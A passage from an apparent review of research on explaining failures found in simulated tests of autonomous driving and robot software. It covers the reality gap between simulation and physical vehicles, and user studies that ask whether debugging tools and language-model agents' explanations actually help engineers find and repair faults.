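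Small vehicles make such experiments cheaper. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a model car around indoor tracks and built a matching simulation. They also tested mixed reality, in which the physical car drives while software adds virtual objects to its sensor data. The table shows the failures in the three settings where the results differed most.

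| System and setting | Simulation | Mixed reality | Physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network, difficult obstacles | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Separate modules, difficult obstacles | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the first row, the simulator gave a false alarm, and in the other two its results could create false confidence. There were few runs, but simulation and reality gave opposite results in every run of the first and third settings. An explanation of the five simulated failures in the first row could pass the removal, reproduction and prediction tests in the simulator and still be irrelevant to the physical car.

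For the system with separate modules, the researchers then applied the removal check to the physical car. They bypassed perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, and the failures fell from four in eight runs to none. This suggests that perception caused the failures, although all four would fall in the same group of eight runs by chance about one time in 13. The researchers could not have found this cause in the simulator, because its ideal sensor data produced no failures.

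*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared simulated tests with tests of a physical vehicle. Failures produced by deliberately corrupting camera images seem to transfer especially badly between the two.

Virtual images were much easier to corrupt than real ones. The resulting failures did not correlate with real-world failures, so the simulation overestimated how many would occur.

### Checking an explanation outside one simulator

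Running the same check in a second simulator removes some false alarms. *SimFusion* (2026) reruns every failure from a simple simulator in a more detailed one, because the simple one may be unreliable. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* assumes that a failure which recurs in all three of its simulators is a real defect. This is risky because all three may have the same unrealistically clean sensor data. Comparing simulators also can't reveal a failure that all of them miss.

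Mixed reality seems better suited to checking explanations. The tester can remove a virtual obstacle between two runs while the physical car, its sensors and the room stay the same. In the model-car experiments, mixed reality matched the physical car's failure counts in all three settings in the table. However, it can't check an explanation that depends on how a real obstacle appears to the sensors, because the obstacle is simulated.

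A test track avoids this limitation but allows few runs. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people and half a day to set up their scenario, then another half day for about 25 runs. That is enough for ten runs with the supposed cause and ten without it. Seven failures with the cause and one without it would be good evidence that it also makes the real car fail, but a difference of five to two could easily be chance.

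## Do the explanations help engineers?

An explanation can pass all these checks and still not help anyone repair the system. "Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are enough to cause the crash" may be correct, but an engineer still wouldn't know where to begin changing the software. Conversely, a tool can help engineers even when they reject its explanations. For each of the Volvo truck incidents, the language-model agents produced a timeline of logged events as well as their explanations. Seegers and colleagues report that in two incidents, both engineers rejected every explanation but agreed that the timeline narrowed the search to the right area.

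To test whether an explanation helps, researchers need to have people diagnose failures with and without it. They can then measure how many people name the true cause, how long they take, and whether their repairs remove the fault or only hide it. Fahmy and colleagues used the improvement from retraining a network to evaluate clusters of heatmaps. That improvement doesn't show whether the clusters help people diagnose failures, because retraining a network doesn't require anyone to understand why it failed.

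Diagnosis time can be a misleading measure of whether explanations help. Suppose four out of ten engineers find a fault without an explanation, in 20 minutes each. With an explanation, eight out of ten find it, four in 20 minutes and four in 40. The explanation has doubled the number of correct diagnoses, but the average time of a successful diagnosis has risen from 20 to 30 minutes. Including unsuccessful attempts can also mislead, because an engineer who gives up after five minutes lowers the average.

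### A ranked list of suspicious code

Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, studied Tarantula, a tool for ordinary software. It ranks the lines of a program by how suspicious they are, based on which lines the passing and failing tests execute. Thirty-four graduate students had 30 minutes for each of two tasks. In one, a square block in Tetris moved upwards when the player rotated it. In the other, a program for reading XML files rejected a valid file.

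In the main experiment, 24 students used the tool on one task and an ordinary debugger on the other. Tetris took an average of 12:42 minutes with the tool and 14:14 without it, and the harder XML task took 20:16 and 22:30. Neither difference was statistically significant, although an earlier trial had found a significant one for Tetris. Among the ten students who solved both tasks, Tetris took 8:51 with the tool and 14:28 without it, a significant difference. But the researchers selected these students based on their results, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of all the students.

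The other ten students all used the tool, but for some of them the researchers had changed the faulty line's position in the tool's ranked list. Moving the line from 7th to 35th place in Tetris made no significant difference, and neither did moving it from 83rd to 16th in the XML program, though ten students are too few to rule out an effect. Usage records suggest that rank may matter less than expected because students skipped up and down the list looking for lines that fitted their own ideas, and some found the fault through a different line in the same function.

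Reaching the faulty line was often not enough either. Of ten students who clicked on it, only one then stopped using the tool, and the others continued for another ten minutes on average. This matters for HINT's scores for finding faulty code, which assume that an engineer who sees the right code will recognise the fault in it.

The tool may have improved the quality of the repairs. The Tetris fault was a wrong setting for the number of ways a square can be turned. Several students without the tool left this setting alone and changed the rotation code to stop the symptom, but none of the students who used the tool did so. Parnin and Orso treat this observation as preliminary.

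### A similar test that passes

In *Causal Testing*, Johnson, Brun and Meliou (2020) gave programmers counterfactuals for ordinary software. Their tool, Holmes, makes many small changes to the input of a failing test, runs the new tests, and shows the passing ones closest to the original. In one example, a program reads the number 0xfade correctly but fails to read 0Xfade because it doesn't check for the prefix with a capital X. Holmes also shows the method calls in the passing and failing runs, although the researchers added these by hand in the experiment.

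Each of the 37 participants, 34 of them students, worked on six real defects in a widely used Java library, three with Holmes and three without.

| Measure | With Holmes | Without Holmes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cause | 96 of 112 (86%) | 88 of 110 (80%) |
| Correct repair, out of repairs made | 80 of 83 (96%) | 80 of 86 (93%) |
| Correct repair, out of all tasks | 80 of 112 (71%) | 80 of 110 (73%) |

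The difference in the rate of correctly identified causes is not significant (p = 0.17). A p-value doesn't give the probability that two groups differ, although the paper interprets this one as an 83% probability that they do. If Holmes raises the rate from 80% to 86%, an experiment would need about 600 tasks in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The small advantage in repairs disappears when tasks without a repair are included.

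Participants also took longer with Holmes on five of the six defects. On the fourth defect, they averaged 17.7 minutes with Holmes and 12.9 without it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that understanding the cause takes time. That is possible, but the extra time didn't produce clearly better diagnoses or repairs.

The participants nevertheless liked the tool. Twenty of the 37 rated the similar passing tests "very useful", while 18 rated at least one of the two kinds of execution record "not useful". These ratings are a reason to show engineers the passing tests before the internal messages, but they aren't evidence that engineers will find the fault sooner.

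### Heatmaps or named features

*Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) compares two levels of explanation for neural networks. A low-level explanation marks the pixels or words that contributed to the output, using LIME or integrated gradients. A high-level explanation gives the values of named features. For handwritten digits, these are brightness, slant and the gaps between strokes. For film reviews, they are the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs.

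Software-engineering researchers completed 48 questionnaires, 29 about digits and 19 about reviews. Each questionnaire showed ten inputs that a network had got wrong, with all three explanations for each. For each input, respondents selected every explanation that seemed a possible reason for the mistake, or selected none.

| Selected as a possible reason | Digits | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 30% | 66% |
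| Named features | 24% | 39% |
| LIME | 22% | 32% |
| None | 37% | 13% |

No method was best for every input. For a 5 with a rounded top, 23 of the 29 researchers chose the integrated-gradients heatmap, which highlighted the pixels that made the digit look like a 9, and five chose the named features. For another digit, 12 chose the features and two chose the heatmap.

Zohdinasab also compared the methods without human judges, by grouping 250 failing inputs for each task by their features and again by their heatmaps. The similarity score is 1 if every group of one kind lies entirely within a group of the other. It averaged about 0.65, so the two methods often group the same failures differently. The score may overstate the agreement, because a group with only one input always counts as a perfect match. An engineer who sees only clusters of heatmaps may therefore miss a pattern that would be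 visible from named features.

The questionnaire measured how plausible the explanations looked. Participants did not have to find or repair anything, and the researchers did not know why the network had made each mistake. A heatmap can show why a person might confuse a 5 with a 9 even if the network made the mistake for another reason.

### Newer studies with engineers and operators

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 involve people who work with robots, drones or language-model agents, but most record participants' opinions. In *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025), a few drone practitioners tried a language-model agent that analyses simulated flights, and one called its analysis "really good". *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) surveyed eight engineers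 at the robot maker ANYbotics about simulation-based testing in general rather than explanations in particular. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), 18 of 20 participants said diagrams of an agent's steps were extremely helpful or essential for understanding complex failures.

The two Volvo engineers rated the timelines on a five-point scale, and both judged that they at least narrowed the search to the right area in 8 of 12 incidents. Neither thought any timeline would have misled them. However, they already knew the repair when they rated the timelines. A clue's value is easier to see once you know the answer, so the timelines may help less during a real investigation.

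*SPINE* (2026) comes closer to measuring actual debugging. The researchers introduced faults into two types of two-armed robot. Seven people debugged one type and nine debugged the other, all with a coding agent. The study compares them with SPINE, a structured workflow of AI agents that has information about the robot and guidance on checking its hardware. An operator still reviews SPINE's work and makes physical repairs. The researchers conclude that such structure can improve robot debugging even for people who already have a capable coding agent.

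SPINE had few repetitions, and the recorded times include unsuccessful attempts, so a shorter time may not mean a faster repair. A trial counted as successful if the robot passed a set of checks and a run under remote control. Passing shows that the robot worked again for a while, but not that anyone understood the fault. The study compares whole workflows, so it can't isolate the effect of an explanation.

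### What the reader must already know

The methods described earlier produce different kinds of output, and each requires different knowledge.

| Output | What the reader needs to know | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, such as "gap under 8 m and speed over 15 m/s" | What the features mean and how the tester chose the runs | Find out why the system fails under these conditions |
| Chart of scores | How the method defines a contribution, and the baseline | Turn a high score into a change that can be tested |
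| Reduced scenario | How the system should behave in it | Find the faulty decision in a shorter run |
| Pair of failing and passing scenarios | Which differences in the system's behaviour to expect | Trace the difference to the software |

Rules and scenario pairs seem the easiest to start with, because an engineer can understand a distance in a rule, or a van that has moved between two scenarios, without knowing how the tool works. She can misread a score if she doesn't know the baseline, even though it looks just as simple. Reduced scenarios require the least statistics, but she has to know the system better than she would for the other explanations.

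The results for Holmes may not apply to pairs of driving scenarios. Its users compared two short pieces of text, such as 0Xfade and 0xfade, whereas a driving scenario may last a minute and produce thousands of messages. A tool could help by finding the moment when the car's behaviour first differs, as ROCAS does with messages between modules.

How useful an explanation is also depends on the reader's job. Some participants in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* had no technical background, and one said of ordinary language-model explanations, "I still don't know what to tell my team to change." A test manager may need only the conditions to avoid, while a developer needs the location of the fault.

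### When a plausible explanation ends the search

A convincing but wrong explanation may do more harm than no explanation if the engineer stops looking. In the ramp incident at Volvo, for example, the agents' first explanation included none of the code that the real repair had changed, but they identified the right code in their third. One engineer accepted both despite knowing the repair. Someone working down the list with the same judgement would have stopped at the first explanation and opened the wrong files.

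Language models have a similar weakness. Seegers and colleagues cite an analysis of 48,000 simulated diagnoses, in which agents rarely abandoned an early theory, even when later evidence contradicted it. But hiding people's theories from every agent would risk missing good explanations. In another Volvo incident, both engineers gave the highest score to an explanation found only by the one agent that had seen the reporter's theory.

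The format of an explanation may affect whether people keep looking. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) asked people to find faults in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some could request video clips of particular behaviour, while others watched a fixed selection of highlights. Those who could make requests scored higher and were more open to new hypotheses, and some revised their first ideas. Parnin and Orso describe an earlier study of 20 people that also favours interaction. Those who could ask a tool called Whyline why a program had behaved in a certain way finished twice as fast as those with an ordinary debugger.

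None of these studies gave engineers a plausible explanation that the researchers knew to be wrong, so none measured the harm directly. Parnin and Orso came closest when they moved the faulty line down the list, but a list of lines is less persuasive than a written account of a cause. Researchers could measure the harm by giving one group of engineers the correct explanation, another a wrong one and a third none. If the engineers given the wrong explanation found the fault less often than those given none, the wrong explanation did harm.

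### How many methods have engineers tried?

Engineers appear to have judged the finished explanations from only two of the methods described earlier for driving software and other physical systems. One engineer reviewed the seven rules that Jodat and colleagues learned for a network controller, and the two Volvo engineers rated the agents' explanations. Neither study compared diagnosis with and without the explanations. The evaluations of reduced scenarios, necessary and sufficient explanations, and counterfactual scenarios measure simulator runs, sizes, distances and success rates instead.

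The wider literature on debugging driving systems has a similar emphasis. Of the 15 papers they reviewed, Shaw and colleagues classify six as evaluations with real-world data or settings, seven as laboratory work and two as studies of existing records. Researchers can show that a method works on data from a real vehicle without testing whether it helps engineers repair that vehicle.

A small experiment can detect a large benefit from explanations. If an explanation raises the share of correct diagnoses from 50% to 80%, about 40 diagnoses in each condition give a good chance of detecting the improvement. Twenty engineers could provide these by diagnosing four failures each, two with an explanation and two without.
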